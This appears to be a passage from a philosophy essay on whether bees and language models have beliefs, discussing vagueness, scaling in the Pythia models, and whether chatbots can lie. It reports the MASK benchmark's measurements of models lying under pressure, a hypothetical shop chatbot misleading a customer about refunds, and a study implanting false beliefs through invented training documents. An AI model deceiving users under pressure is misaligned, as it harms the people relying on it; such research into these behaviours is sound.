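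Some weak evidence against uniformity comes from Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who found that models can represent truth in one way for positive statements about cities and in another for negative ones. Herrmann and Levinstein say that better methods might reveal a pattern that works for both. But if a model can come to satisfy the uniformity condition because we have improved our instruments, the condition seems to be partly about us. Herrmann and Levinstein accept this, and say that a model with many separate ways of tracking truth would have beliefs in some sense, though no single representation of truth. So a model with low uniformity might still have beliefs that are hard to read.

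The model can satisfy all four conditions to some degree. Herrmann and Levinstein think that the better a representation satisfies them, the more helpful it is to call it belief-like, and they don't set a minimum. They are also looking for only one kind of representation, and they accept that on many theories a creature can have beliefs without an internal label for "true". A bee might do poorly on a test built around sentences even if it tracks the location of clover very well.

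### Scoring the bee and the model

Suppose we score both from 0 to 1 on four abilities. *Evidence* is how well they change their states in response to new information and keep the change. *Inference* is how freely they combine what they have learned. *Breadth* is how many subjects their states cover, and *use in action* is how far those states guide what they do. The scores are invented, and the model in this example only answers questions.

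| | Evidence | Inference | Breadth | Use in action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bee | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Model | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

The simplest way to get a single score is to take the average. This gives every ability a weight of 0.25:

- Bee: (0.8 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.9) ÷ 4 = 0.50
- Model: (0.5 + 0.7 + 0.9 + 0.3) ÷ 4 = 0.60

So the model is ahead. But someone might think that responding to evidence and guiding action are what matter most about belief, and give these a weight of 0.4 each and the other two 0.1 each:

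- Bee: 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.71
- Model: 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.48

The bee is now well ahead, although neither of them has changed. If evidence and action always have the same weight as each other, and so do inference and breadth, the bee leads once evidence and action together get more than about 59 per cent of the total weight.

Equal weights aren't neutral, because they depend on how we divide up the abilities. Suppose we split use in action into finding good things and avoiding bad ones, and the bee scores 0.9 on both and the model 0.3 on both. With five equally weighted abilities, the bee averages 0.58 and the model 0.54. Birch and colleagues face the same difficulty, since they could divide each of their dimensions further. They say we have to be pragmatic about how finely to divide them. This is reasonable for comparing species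 one dimension at a time, but it is a poor basis for a single total.

### When is one thing more of a believer than another?

As we saw with Moon's millionaires, a professor isn't more of a believer than a toddler. But we can still ask whether one doubtful case is closer than another to being a clear believer.

Sometimes the weights don't affect the ranking. Suppose engineers connect the model to a lasting memory and use it as an agent, which carries out tasks by searching the web and running programs. Its score for evidence rises to 0.8 and its score for use in action to 0.9, so its profile is (0.8, 0.7, 0.9, 0.9). It now equals the bee on two abilities and beats it on the other two, so its total is higher whatever positive weights we choose.

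The model is ahead of the bee on every weighting only if it scores at least as high as the bee on every ability. If the bee scores higher on even one, we can put the bee ahead by giving that ability nearly all the weight.

But we can reject some weightings. One that gave 99 per cent to breadth would rank an encyclopedia near the top, though an encyclopedia believes nothing. It would also rank the model above many people, since few people know about both mosses and Swedish kings. We can reject this weighting because it gets clear cases wrong, just as we reject a sharpening of "has beliefs" that does so. One thing is closer to being a clear believer than another if it ranks higher on every weighting that we have no good reason to reject. If both of the weightings we tried for the bee and the original model are reasonable, then "which is more of a believer?" has no answer, and learning more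 about bees wouldn't give us one.

A weighted total may be the wrong way to combine the scores, because it lets a high score on one ability make up for a very low score on another. The encyclopedia might score 1 for breadth, but it doesn't use what is printed in it, and perhaps nothing should make up for that. We could multiply the scores instead, so that a zero on any ability gives a total of zero. The model then beats the bee, by about 0.095 to 0.014, because the bee's breadth is so narrow. The agent still beats the bee, and the bee can't overtake it under any rule in which a higher score on an ability never lowers the total.

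### Does the bee have beliefs or not?

Some readers will think that all this avoids the question. They asked whether the bee has beliefs, and the answer was four numbers.

Birch and colleagues can partly set aside the question of which animals are conscious, because their profiles describe what form an animal's consciousness takes. A profile of a snail's experience would presuppose that the snail has experience. The bee's four scores describe the abilities that our question is about without presupposing that it has beliefs, much as the number and length of Jones's hairs describe what makes him bald or not.

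We still have to decide which profiles are good enough. Suppose a total of 0.55 is enough for having beliefs. With equal weights, the model has beliefs and the bee doesn't, and the other weights reverse this result. If both weightings are acceptable, the bee and the model are both borderline believers, for opposite reasons. Anyone who knows this and still insists on a yes or a no is asking for a further fact, which the weights don't settle. An epistemicist would say that there is such a fact. She would have to accept that our use of "has beliefs" somehow determines both the exact weights and the cutoff, and that we can't know what they are.

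So a profile can show why the yes-or-no question is hard and what a decision either way would depend on, though it doesn't remove the question. It also limits the possible answers, because if the bee has beliefs and only these four abilities matter, the agent has them too. People who think believers must be conscious will say the list is incomplete. If they add consciousness as a fifth item and the bee does better on it, the agent is no longer ahead however the items are weighted.

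### Is belief a single psychological kind?

A deeper objection is that scores like these measure the wrong thing. Iron pyrites, or fool's gold, would score highly for yellowness and shine, but it isn't borderline gold, because gold is an element and pyrites is a compound of iron and sulphur. Perhaps belief is also a definite kind of thing, and a bee or a language model merely resembles a believer.

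Fodor thought that beliefs are something like stored sentences. As Shevlin explains, he also required a thinker to be able to have an unlimited number of different thoughts and to recombine their parts, so that someone who can think that the dog chased the cat can also think that the cat chased the dog. On his view, a system without this structure could behave just like a believer and still have no beliefs.

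Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum have proposed a more specific list of features. People acquire beliefs automatically and can't stop themselves from doing so. Evidence against a belief makes them uncomfortable and motivates them to reduce the discomfort. Beliefs grow stronger over time if nothing disturbs them, or if they come to mind repeatedly. Shevlin thinks language models are unlikely to meet these conditions, and it isn't obvious that bees do.

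Shevlin replies that we can look for kinds at more than one level. The light-detecting cells in the eyes of vertebrates work differently from those of many insects and molluscs, since light raises the electrical charge across the cell in one type and lowers it in the other. A scientist who studies vertebrate vision should treat the vertebrate mechanism as essential, but one who studies vision in all animals shouldn't. In the same way, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum may be right about human belief, and there may also be a broader kind that includes our beliefs and some states of other systems. Shevlin asks us to imagine aliens with cities, art and science but without hunger, pain or any of our emotions. It is hard to see how we could make sense of what they did without supposing they had beliefs of some sort.

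The aliens seem to be a good reason not to build discomfort into the definition of belief. They don't show that language models belong to the same broad kind as people, and Shevlin admits that a search for such a kind might fail. He also accepts that whether some words apply to a thing depends on how it works inside. Some people who report having no mental images can still do tasks that most of us do by picturing objects rotating. We say that they do the tasks without mental images, not that they have a different sort of mental image. Shevlin thinks "belief" is less like "mental image" and more like "fly", which we use for aeroplanes as well as birds. The case of the octopuses whose mechanism differs from that of crows supports him.

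Even if Fodor or Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum are right, the features they consider essential to belief can be present in part. A bee might be able to recombine only some of what it represents, and a state might grow only slightly stronger with repetition, or only sometimes. "Has beliefs" could then still have borderline cases, though different ones. But on the realist view, a high score on one feature would not make up for the absence of another. If discomfort at contrary evidence is essential to belief and the model has none, then it clearly has no beliefs, however much information it has about moss.

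## A family of language models: small steps in scale

A language model's *parameters* are the numbers that training adjusts. The smallest model in the Pythia family has 14 million and the largest has 12 billion. Perhaps a model with enough parameters has beliefs and a tiny one has none. If so, the family resembles the line of ancestors, except that anyone can download the models and test them.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released Pythia so that researchers could study how language models change with size and during training. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) described eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They trained each size once on the Pile, a large collection of English text, and once on a copy with near-duplicates removed, making 16 models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) reports that there are now ten sizes: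 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, and 1, 1.4, 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion.

A *checkpoint* is a copy of a model's parameters saved at one moment during training. Each Pythia model has 154 checkpoints. *Post-training* is further training that teaches a model to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Pythia models haven't had any, so they only continue the text they receive.

### Which steps are small enough?

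One way to arrange the Pythia models is by size, but the steps are too big for a sorites. Each model has between 1.4 and 2.6 times as many parameters as the one before it. If each man in a row of ten had twice as much hair as the man before him, nobody would find it absurd to draw the line for "bald" between two of them. Neighbouring models also differ in more than size. The model with 410 million parameters processes text in 24 stages, or layers, while the one with a billion has only 16, though each layer is wider.

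The second arrangement follows one model through its training. At the start, its parameters are random numbers and it writes gibberish. In each training step, it processes about two million *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and all its parameters change slightly. EleutherAI saved a copy before the first step, then after 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 steps, and then after every thousand up to 143,000. By the end, neighbouring copies are very close, since the last thousand steps add only 0.7 per cent to the training. The gaps are larger early on, when the amount of training doubles between steps 1,000 and 2,000. But the text and its order are public, so someone could repeat the training and save a copy after every step. That would give 143,001 versions of one model, with differences small enough for any sorites argument.

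The series would still lack a clear believer. The model made of random numbers clearly has no beliefs, but the finished model doesn't clearly have them, as the living woman at the end of the line of ancestors does. Even the largest Pythia model is far weaker than the language models people use in 2026, and philosophers disagree about whether those have beliefs. If nothing in the series has beliefs, the tolerance premise is true of it, as it is of a row of pebbles arranged by weight. So we can't use this series to show that there are borderline believers unless we have a separate reason to think that some later version has beliefs.

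### Ten runs of one size

Suppose a model with 160 million parameters does better on a test than one with 70 million. Before we credit the difference to size, we need to know how much two models of the same size can differ. Training involves chance, because the parameters start as random numbers and the model sees the text in random order. A number called the *seed* fixes these random choices, so researchers can change the seed and train the model again.

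Van der Wal and colleagues did this nine more times for each of the five smallest sizes, which made ten runs of each size, including the originals. On tests where the models did better than guessing, larger models consistently scored higher than smaller ones. Runs of the same size usually scored about the same, and the difference between them was usually smaller than the difference between neighbouring sizes. On some harder tests, no size did better than chance.

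Two of the ten runs with 410 million parameters were exceptions. Their ability to predict text suddenly got worse during training, and they finished well behind the other eight. An unlucky seed can therefore make a model much worse, just as number 640 in the line of ancestors might have been less clever than her mother. The experiment stopped at 410 million parameters because larger models cost too much to train repeatedly. We should be especially careful when comparing single runs with 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters, because those are the closest neighbours in the family.

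Runs with similar scores also got different questions right. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with *Cohen's kappa*, which is 1 if two runs always give the same answer and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would predict. By the end of training it was about 0.5. On a test with four options, all chosen equally often, two runs would agree 25 per cent of the time by chance, so a kappa of 0.5 means that they agree on 62.5 per cent of the questions. They give different answers to more than a third of them. If these answers expressed beliefs, two runs of one size would have about the same number of true beliefs, but not the same ones. (This measure compares runs of one size, so it doesn't tell us whether models of different sizes agree even less.)

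Models don't always improve with more training. The smaller ones lost some accuracy between roughly the 10,000th and 100,000th training steps. If believing depends on abilities like those the tests measure, a small model might come closest to having beliefs partway through its training and then move further away.

Van der Wal and colleagues also used a statistical method to divide each run into phases, based on measurements of the parameters. In every run with 160 million parameters, the first change of phase came after 2,000 steps. But the method puts every checkpoint in exactly one of five phases, so it would give each phase a first checkpoint even if the model changed perfectly smoothly. The change may therefore not be the sort of definite event a first believer would need, even though it looks like one.

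### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described *emergent abilities*, which small models lack and larger models have. On one arithmetic test, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they had about 13 billion parameters, and then did much better. If abilities can appear suddenly as models grow, perhaps belief can too.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from how researchers had scored the tests. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns a point only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

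| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.85 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |

The first column rises by 0.05 each time, but the second rises by 0.09, then 0.15, then 0.25. Someone who tested only the first and last of these models would find an ability almost absent in one and usually present in the other. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave partial credit on arithmetic problems, the GPT-3 models improved much more smoothly.

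The change in the second column is still real. A telephone number with one wrong digit is useless, so for some purposes only the whole answer matters. If believing something required ten abilities to work together, a creature might go from rarely managing it to usually managing it while each ability improved only a little. The rise would be steep, but there would be no sharp boundary. Between success rates of 0.11 and 0.60 there are models that succeed a third of the time, and tests of a few widely spaced sizes can easily miss them.

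Pythia also shows some fairly abrupt changes. Biderman and colleagues found that after 65,000 training steps, models with at least 2.8 billion parameters began to do better on questions whose key terms appeared often in the training text. Earlier checkpoints didn't show this effect, and smaller models mostly never developed it. Van der Wal and colleagues found that models of every size they trained began to give non-random answers after about 1,000 steps. Other researchers had found that around this point, language models develop a mechanism for continuing a pattern that appeared earlier in the same text. Copying a pattern is much less than believing something, but the appearance of this mechanism is a little like the new connection between two groups of nerve cells.

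### Are larger models more coherent?

A believer's states should fit together, so several research teams have tested whether larger models are more consistent. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, using 500 short descriptions such as "You receive a pet parrot". They then looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced them in fewer than 1 per cent.

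One of the tests involved beliefs as well as preferences. A model should value "a Democrat wins the presidency" at roughly the average of the values it gives to each Democratic candidate's winning, weighted by how likely each is to win. Nobody told the models these probabilities. More capable models came closer to the right value, which suggests that they combined their preferences with something like expectations about the election. Mazeika and colleagues often ranked the models by their scores on a test of general knowledge, so many of these results are about capability and only indirectly about size.

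In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue that it is too easy to find a consistent ranking in a fixed list of choices. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most attractive, and compared every version with the same 30 alternatives. For instance, a model that prefers a drug that eases a disease over winning a car should also prefer a drug that cures the disease over the car. A model passed a comparison only if it never became less likely to choose an outcome as the outcome improved.

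| Model | Passed without reasoning first | Passed with reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The middle-sized model did best both times, and the smallest model beat both larger ones when it had time to reason and they didn't. The test is strict, since one small dip among seven versions counts as a failure. But it was equally strict for all three models, so that doesn't explain why the largest came second.

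Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested something closer to belief. Bayes' theorem says how much a piece of evidence should change the odds between two possibilities. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to Jane Austen and William Shakespeare being a speaker's favourite novelist. The speaker then says that she prefers social observers. If the model treats this remark as four times as likely from an Austen reader as from a Shakespeare reader, the odds should change from 1:1 to 4:1 in favour of Austen. Imran and colleagues compared the predicted change in odds with the actual change in 6,460 cases and calculated the correlation, which would be 1 for a perfect match.

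The correlation rose with size in all five families tested, with one exception among the GPT-2 models. In Pythia, it went from 0.505 for the smallest model tested to 0.681 for the largest. Even the largest changed its odds too little. At its average rate, the odds in the example would go to only about 1.7 to 1. Four Pythia models followed through training showed no statistically significant improvement, so the evidence for a steady rise comes from comparing models of different sizes, which are separated by large steps. The paper also treats the probability a model gives to certain words as its confidence in what the words mean, and acknowledges that this may not match any state that would guide action.

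Something can also be consistent just because it commits itself to nothing, like a pebble. *Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) points out that a model can avoid contradictions by giving a low probability to both a statement and its denial, so that it commits itself to neither. In the Llama 3 family, the eight-billion-parameter model seemed more consistent than the one-billion-parameter model, but it also committed itself much less often. If we counted only contradictions, we might mistake growing caution for a growing system of beliefs.

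More capable models also seem better at matching their bets to their stated probabilities. Smolin and Wilder give the example of a model that calls an event 60 per cent likely but rejects a bet on it at 2 to 1. Mismatches like this are much rarer in the most capable models. A weaker model's conflicting answers sometimes seem to come from one underlying estimate that it converts badly into numbers. If so, the weaker model does have an estimate, just as a child who can't yet use percentages may still expect rain.

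### Implanting a false belief

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to give language models new beliefs. They wrote tens of thousands of invented documents, for example recipes and textbooks that said to bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, and trained a model on them. To measure how deeply the model believed the claim, they looked at three things:

- whether it used the claim in related tasks, such as writing a program for a smart oven;
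- whether it kept to the claim when another model argued against it;
- whether its activations for the claim looked like those for true statements.

The cake claim did well, but results were more mixed for a claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance rather than the square. The model used the false law to solve physics problems, but when asked to criticise a text that stated the law, it could identify it as false. This is a little like Juliet's opinion about racial equality, which guides what she says in a debate but not how she marks essays.

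To study the effect of model size, Slocum and colleagues implanted six false claims in models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. On open-ended questions, belief in the claims was high and changed little with size. When the models had to choose between the true and false versions, the larger ones chose the false version more often. Slocum and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from the same number of documents.

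Their measure compares an implanted claim with what the same model learned in ordinary training. It can be used to check whether an edit has worked, but not whether the model believes anything. Even if none of the model's states were beliefs, an implanted claim could still behave exactly like what the model learned in training.

Another measure shows no clear trend. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) tested 12 models with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used probes to sort statements into those a model treats as true, as false or as neither. Then they measured how often the model still treats a "true" statement as true when considering it together with another statement it doesn't reject. If it does so for 176 out of 200 such statements, the belief's stability is 0.88. A model may be equally confident that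 Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but its belief about Oslo will be less stable if it hasn't ruled out that Oslo is in Sweden.

Stability was not consistently related to the number of parameters or layers. It depended more on the subject, and beliefs about the locations of cities were more stable than beliefs about medicines or the meanings of words. When two beliefs started with similar confidence, the less stable one usually changed more after a user disagreed with it, although many individual results were too uncertain to show a difference on their own.

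A believer should change its mind when it gets good evidence, so stability isn't always a virtue. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) reports that a Gemma 3 model with a billion parameters almost always went along with what the text it was given asserted, and that larger Gemma 3 models did so less. The Qwen3 models mostly went along with the text at every size. A model that never accepted anything new would be no closer to being a clear believer than a model that hardly has opinions of its own because it accepts whatever it has just read.

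A larger model can improve on one of these measures without improving on another, as the capacity profiles of the bee and the language model would lead us to expect. So it is too simple to say that larger models are closer to having beliefs.

### Representations in the machine

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) split the question of whether language models have beliefs and desires into two. They ask whether the models have inner states that represent the world, and whether those states dispose them to act. On the first question, they argue that language models meet the main conditions of several philosophical theories of representation, drawing partly on research into what happens inside the models.

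In a well-known example, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without ever showing it a board. They could still work out from its activations which squares held which pieces. When they changed the activations to represent a different position, the model's next moves suited that position, so it is hard to say that the model had only memorised which moves tend to follow which.

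Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious about action, and think it is an open question whether language models have stable enough dispositions to act. Models that work as agents offer more evidence about this than a chatbot does, because we can watch what they do over a long task. But *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a gap between the preferences language models state and how they behave. The stated preferences of seven models fitted consistent rankings very well, and a model with only nine billion parameters did about as well as the rest. Consistent answers may therefore tell us little about what a model would do.

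On this approach, a model could gradually become a believer as it grew. At first, its representations might be accurate about only a few things, or guide its answers only some of the time. The Othello model represents a board, but it would be strange to say that it clearly has beliefs about Othello.

### Will we have to decide?

Schwitzgebel thinks that whether robots believe things will partly be up to us. A future robot might fit the usual pattern of belief in ways no person or animal ever has. It might reason and act as we do but feel nothing, or hold thousands of conversations at once and remember none of them. Our past use of the word "belief" may not settle what to say about such a robot. We could then choose the most useful way of speaking.

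This seems right about real borderline cases, and it is less troubling than deciding whether a snail feels pain. If we already know what a robot remembers, how it reasons and what it will do, we may not be missing anything important when we decide whether to call its states beliefs.

But agreeing to call the Pythia model of random numbers a believer wouldn't make it one, because that would only change the meaning of the word. We could stipulate that a language model has beliefs if it has at least 10 billion parameters, much as a law can set the age of adulthood at 18. That would be a sharp cutoff but a poor one, because a badly trained model with 11 billion parameters might be able to do less than a good one with 9 billion.

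### The wrong kind of thing

Some philosophers and computer scientists think that no number of parameters could be enough. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text can't learn what the text means, because it never encounters what the words are about. Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang argue that thinking requires responding rationally to evidence, and that ChatGPT doesn't. Ajayi and colleagues mention a third view, that a language model can play an enormous number of characters and isn't any one of them. If it argues equally well as an astronomer and as someone who thinks the earth is flat, it is unclear which opinion is its own.

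If any of these arguments is right about language models in general, the Pythia series contains neither believers nor borderline believers, and would be like a row of encyclopedias, each one page longer than the last. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that the first argument leaves open whether text can give a model representations of the world. The Othello model supports them to some extent, since it learned about a board from lists of moves alone. But ordinary text doesn't determine the state of the world the way a list of legal moves completely determines the position on an Othello board.

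Evidence about scale bears more on the argument from rationality. If larger models respond to evidence better, as Imran and colleagues found, a big enough model might respond well enough to count as rational. Defenders could say that being rational takes more than getting the odds nearly right, but they would then have to explain what else it takes and why a larger model couldn't have it.

The argument from characters may show only that we have been attributing beliefs to the wrong thing. Smolin and Wilder distinguish the model itself from a running copy of it with a particular conversation history, and from a character that the copy plays. They found that what a model seems to believe can change while it reasons through a question, so two copies of the same model may come to differ. Perhaps the file of parameters has no beliefs but some of the conversations it makes possible do. The models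 in the two Pythia series would then not be candidates for belief themselves, though each could produce many conversations that are.

None of these views rules out borderline believers elsewhere. Someone who thinks belief requires contact with the world could start with a model that has only processed text and connect it to a camera for one second a day, then two, and so on. She would have as much trouble finding the first believer in that series as a gradualist has finding the first believer in the series of ancestors.

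### Comparing two neighbours

Suppose somebody claims that the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters has no beliefs and that the next size up, with 6.9 billion, does. Both processed the same text in the same order, so any differences between them must come from their size and design or from chance. Training each model ten times with different seeds would help to separate the effects of chance from those of size and design. If the larger model were reliably better at changing its odds in response to evidence, we would have learned that this ability depends on size. We would still need a theory of belief to determine whether the ability matters and how much of it is enough.

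If two versions of one model are a single training step apart, anyone who says that only the later one has beliefs should be able to point to something it can do that the earlier one can't. A tiny adjustment to each parameter will hardly ever produce such a difference. An epistemicist could still think there is a hidden cutoff between the two versions, but she couldn't give it as a reason for treating them differently. If someone thinks that neither version has beliefs, the smallness of the step gives her no reason to change her mind.

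## A chatbot that says something false: lying and responsibility

Omar wants to return a kettle he bought nine days ago. The shop's chatbot, which runs on a language model, tells him a refund is impossible. But the shop gives refunds for 30 days, and the chatbot says so whenever somebody asks what the policy is. Its instructions, which Omar can't see, contain the policy but also tell it to keep refunds to a minimum. When Omar finds out, he says the chatbot lied to him.

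On a common definition, to lie is to assert something one believes to be false. Many philosophers add that a liar must intend the hearer to believe it. A shop assistant who had misread the policy would not be lying if she told Omar that a refund was impossible, because she would believe what she said. So whether the chatbot lied depends partly on whether it believed that Omar could have a refund, and it may be a borderline believer.

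### What "it lied" would mean

Suppose the chatbot meets every other requirement for lying, and that if it has any beliefs, one of them is that refunds are allowed. An epistemicist would say that it either lied or didn't, but that nobody can know which. A supervaluationist would say that "it lied" is neither true nor false, and a degree theorist would say that "it lied" is partly true.

A supervaluationist can still say "if the chatbot has beliefs, it lied", which is true on every acceptable sharpening. Suppose a second chatbot's instructions contain the wrong policy, and it tells everyone that refunds are impossible. If it has beliefs, it believes what it says, so it clearly didn't lie either way. We can describe this difference between the two chatbots without deciding whether either has beliefs.

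The other requirements may also be borderline. Suppose it is true to degree 0.7 that the chatbot asserted that a refund is impossible, 0.6 that it believed this to be false, and 0.4 that it intended Omar to believe it. By Łukasiewicz's rule for "and", "it lied" is true to degree 0.4. By Edgington's rules, it could have any verity from 0 to 0.4, depending on how the three requirements are connected. Under both theories, the figure can't exceed the lowest of the three, so adding requirements to the definition of lying can never make "it lied" truer. The degree to which something is a lie is also separate from how serious the lie is. A man who falsely tells his aunt that he loves the scarf she knitted is clearly lying, though about something unimportant.

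### Can a chatbot assert anything?

Someone who says "a refund is impossible" to test a microphone isn't asserting it, so she can't be lying. Some philosophers think that chatbots never assert anything either. Williams and Bayne (2024) begin *Chatting with Bots* with three reasons to think that chatbots do make assertions. First, informing people is arguably part of a chatbot's purpose. Second, chatbots seem to do different things with words, such as telling stories and answering questions, since a false sentence in a story someone asked for doesn't worry us as a false answer does. Third, a chatbot can often defend or explain an answer, or retract it when someone shows that it is wrong, as we expect of people who assert things.

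However, asserting something may require understanding it, having beliefs and intentions, keeping track of what the hearer thinks, and being subject to the rules of assertion. Assertion can't require believing what you say, since liars assert things they don't believe. But the philosopher Bernard Williams thought the concept of assertion is tied to "deciding to say something which does or does not mirror what you believe". If so, only something that can have beliefs can assert. It may then be borderline whether the chatbot asserted anything for the same reason that it is borderline whether it believed anything. Deciding to count it as a believer would remove much of the doubt about both.

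Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, rely on the rules of assertion instead. They argue that to assert something, a speaker must produce statements whose function is to describe things, and others must be able to sanction it for breaking the rules. A language model trained only to predict text fails the first requirement. A model with further training for correctness may meet it, but they think such a model still fails the second. On their account, we can sanction a speaker only if we keep track of its credibility, it responds to our doing so, and losing credibility is bad for it. They imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough reports, it cleans and recalibrates itself. Pressing the button still isn't a sanction, because nothing is bad for a thermometer.

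This doesn't mean that every lie must put the liar's interests at risk. A man who is leaving town forever can lie to a shopkeeper without caring what the shopkeeper will think of him. Butlin and Viebahn need only say that he is the sort of thing that a loss of credibility can harm.

Williams and Bayne think such arguments show only that chatbots have some features of assertion and lack others. They compare chatbots to toddlers. If a toddler answers "zoo!" when her father asks what she did today, it is unclear whether she has asserted that she went to the zoo, just as it is unclear whether a child who manages a few hesitant steps can walk. They call this stage *proto-assertion*. The self-cleaning thermometer doesn't reach this stage, because it can't explain its readings or switch from reporting to telling a story.

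Mitchell Green and Jan Michel doubt that anything could be partly a speech act, because asserting and promising are "qualitative rather than quantitative notions". But this is like Moon's point about belief. Even if one person can't assert something more than another does, there may be borderline cases of asserting it.

Like Egan's "bimagination", proto-assertion could be either a separate kind of thing or a borderline case. If it is a separate kind, the chatbot clearly didn't lie to Omar, but if it is a borderline case of assertion, it may be unclear whether the chatbot lied. Williams and Bayne say that proto-assertion is distinct from full assertion, but their argument seems to fit borderline cases better. It relies on features, such as understanding, that a speaker can have in part, and no new feature appears between non-assertion and full assertion.

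### Quasi-belief

We can describe what the chatbot did without deciding whether it lied. Chalmers says in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that the systems we talk to are "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Roughly, a system quasi-believes a claim if we can suitably interpret it, from its behaviour, as believing that claim. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers uses the definition only for his new term and leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs.

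So we can say that the chatbot quasi-believed that refunds were allowed and told Omar that they weren't. From this we can predict that it will probably mislead the next customer who wants money back and tell the truth to one who is merely curious. The term "quasi-believes" leaves open whether the chatbot really believes this, so it is an easy mistake to say that it "only" quasi-believes it, which implies that it doesn't. Quasi-belief can also have borderline cases. If the chatbot states the policy correctly in seven neutral conversations out of ten, it may be unclear whether that is consistent enough to count as quasi-belief.

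Chalmers also argues that we are talking to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, not to an abstract model. If he is right, the entity that told Omar a refund was impossible is not the one that told other customers about the 30 days, and their conversations are only indirect evidence of what the chatbot in Omar's conversation quasi-believed. We would have more direct evidence if the chatbot gave Omar the correct policy later in the same conversation, once he had stopped asking for money.

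### Counting lies

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, tried to measure how often language models lie. They collected more than 1,500 examples, each built around a factual claim, such as that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent. In each example, a *pressure prompt* gives the model a task for which a false answer would be convenient. The test then goes as follows:

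1. The model responds to the pressure prompt.
2. Researchers ask it about the same claim three times without any pressure. If the claim is a yes-or-no matter, they add two indirect questions.
3. If the neutral answers agree with one another, they count as the model's belief.
4. If the response under pressure contradicts that belief, it counts as a lie.

Evasive responses don't count as lies, and neither do cases in which the neutral answers are inconsistent. Omar's conversation resembles one of the benchmark's six kinds of example, which *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes as giving a model certain facts privately and encouraging it to tell the user something false. Researchers skip the neutral questions for these examples because they have already given the model the facts.

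Ren and colleagues tested 30 models, including these:

| Model | Examples on which it lied, by this measure |
|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 63.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.5% |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% |

These figures show that a chatbot can know the facts and still say something else, though developers have since replaced the models tested, so the figures don't show how today's chatbots would do. In a comparison of 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

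The way lies are counted might explain part of that second result. Suppose a small model gives consistent neutral answers in 50 examples out of 100 and contradicts 20 of them under pressure, while a large model gives consistent answers in 90 and contradicts 36. Each model contradicts 40 per cent of the beliefs it has according to the test, but their lying rates are 20 per cent and 36 per cent because the large model has more beliefs to contradict. Ren and colleagues find that larger models pass the consistency checks more often. In some analyses they leave out examples without a consistent belief, which avoids the problem.

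The benchmark can show that a model's answers conflict, but calling the conflict a lie requires two more assumptions. One is that consistent neutral answers express a belief. Ren and colleagues cite research on models' internal representations to support this, and they accept that a model that believed nothing couldn't lie. The other is that the model intends to deceive, which they wrote into the situations and didn't test for separately. These assumptions matter because answers can conflict without anything having lied. Suppose a telephone line plays recorded messages. Callers who press 1 for information hear in all five recordings that refunds are allowed, while callers who press 2 to complain hear that refunds are impossible. The recordings conflict just as the chatbot's answers do, but nobody would say that the telephone line had lied, though its owner may have.

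As a check, Ren and colleagues followed up GPT-4o's responses in the same conversation with a question that removed the pressure and asked whether it had lied. Its answers agreed with the benchmark's verdicts 83.6 per cent of the time, which gives the measure some support. But a model could reread the conversation and recognise a false statement whoever had written it, so it isn't clear that GPT-4o was reporting what it had believed a moment earlier.

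### "Lied" in ordinary speech and in the news

In *Can a Robot Lie?* (2021), the philosopher Markus Kneer found that people were as willing to say that a robot had lied as that a human had. They also credited robots with intentions to deceive, and blamed a lying robot as much as a lying person.

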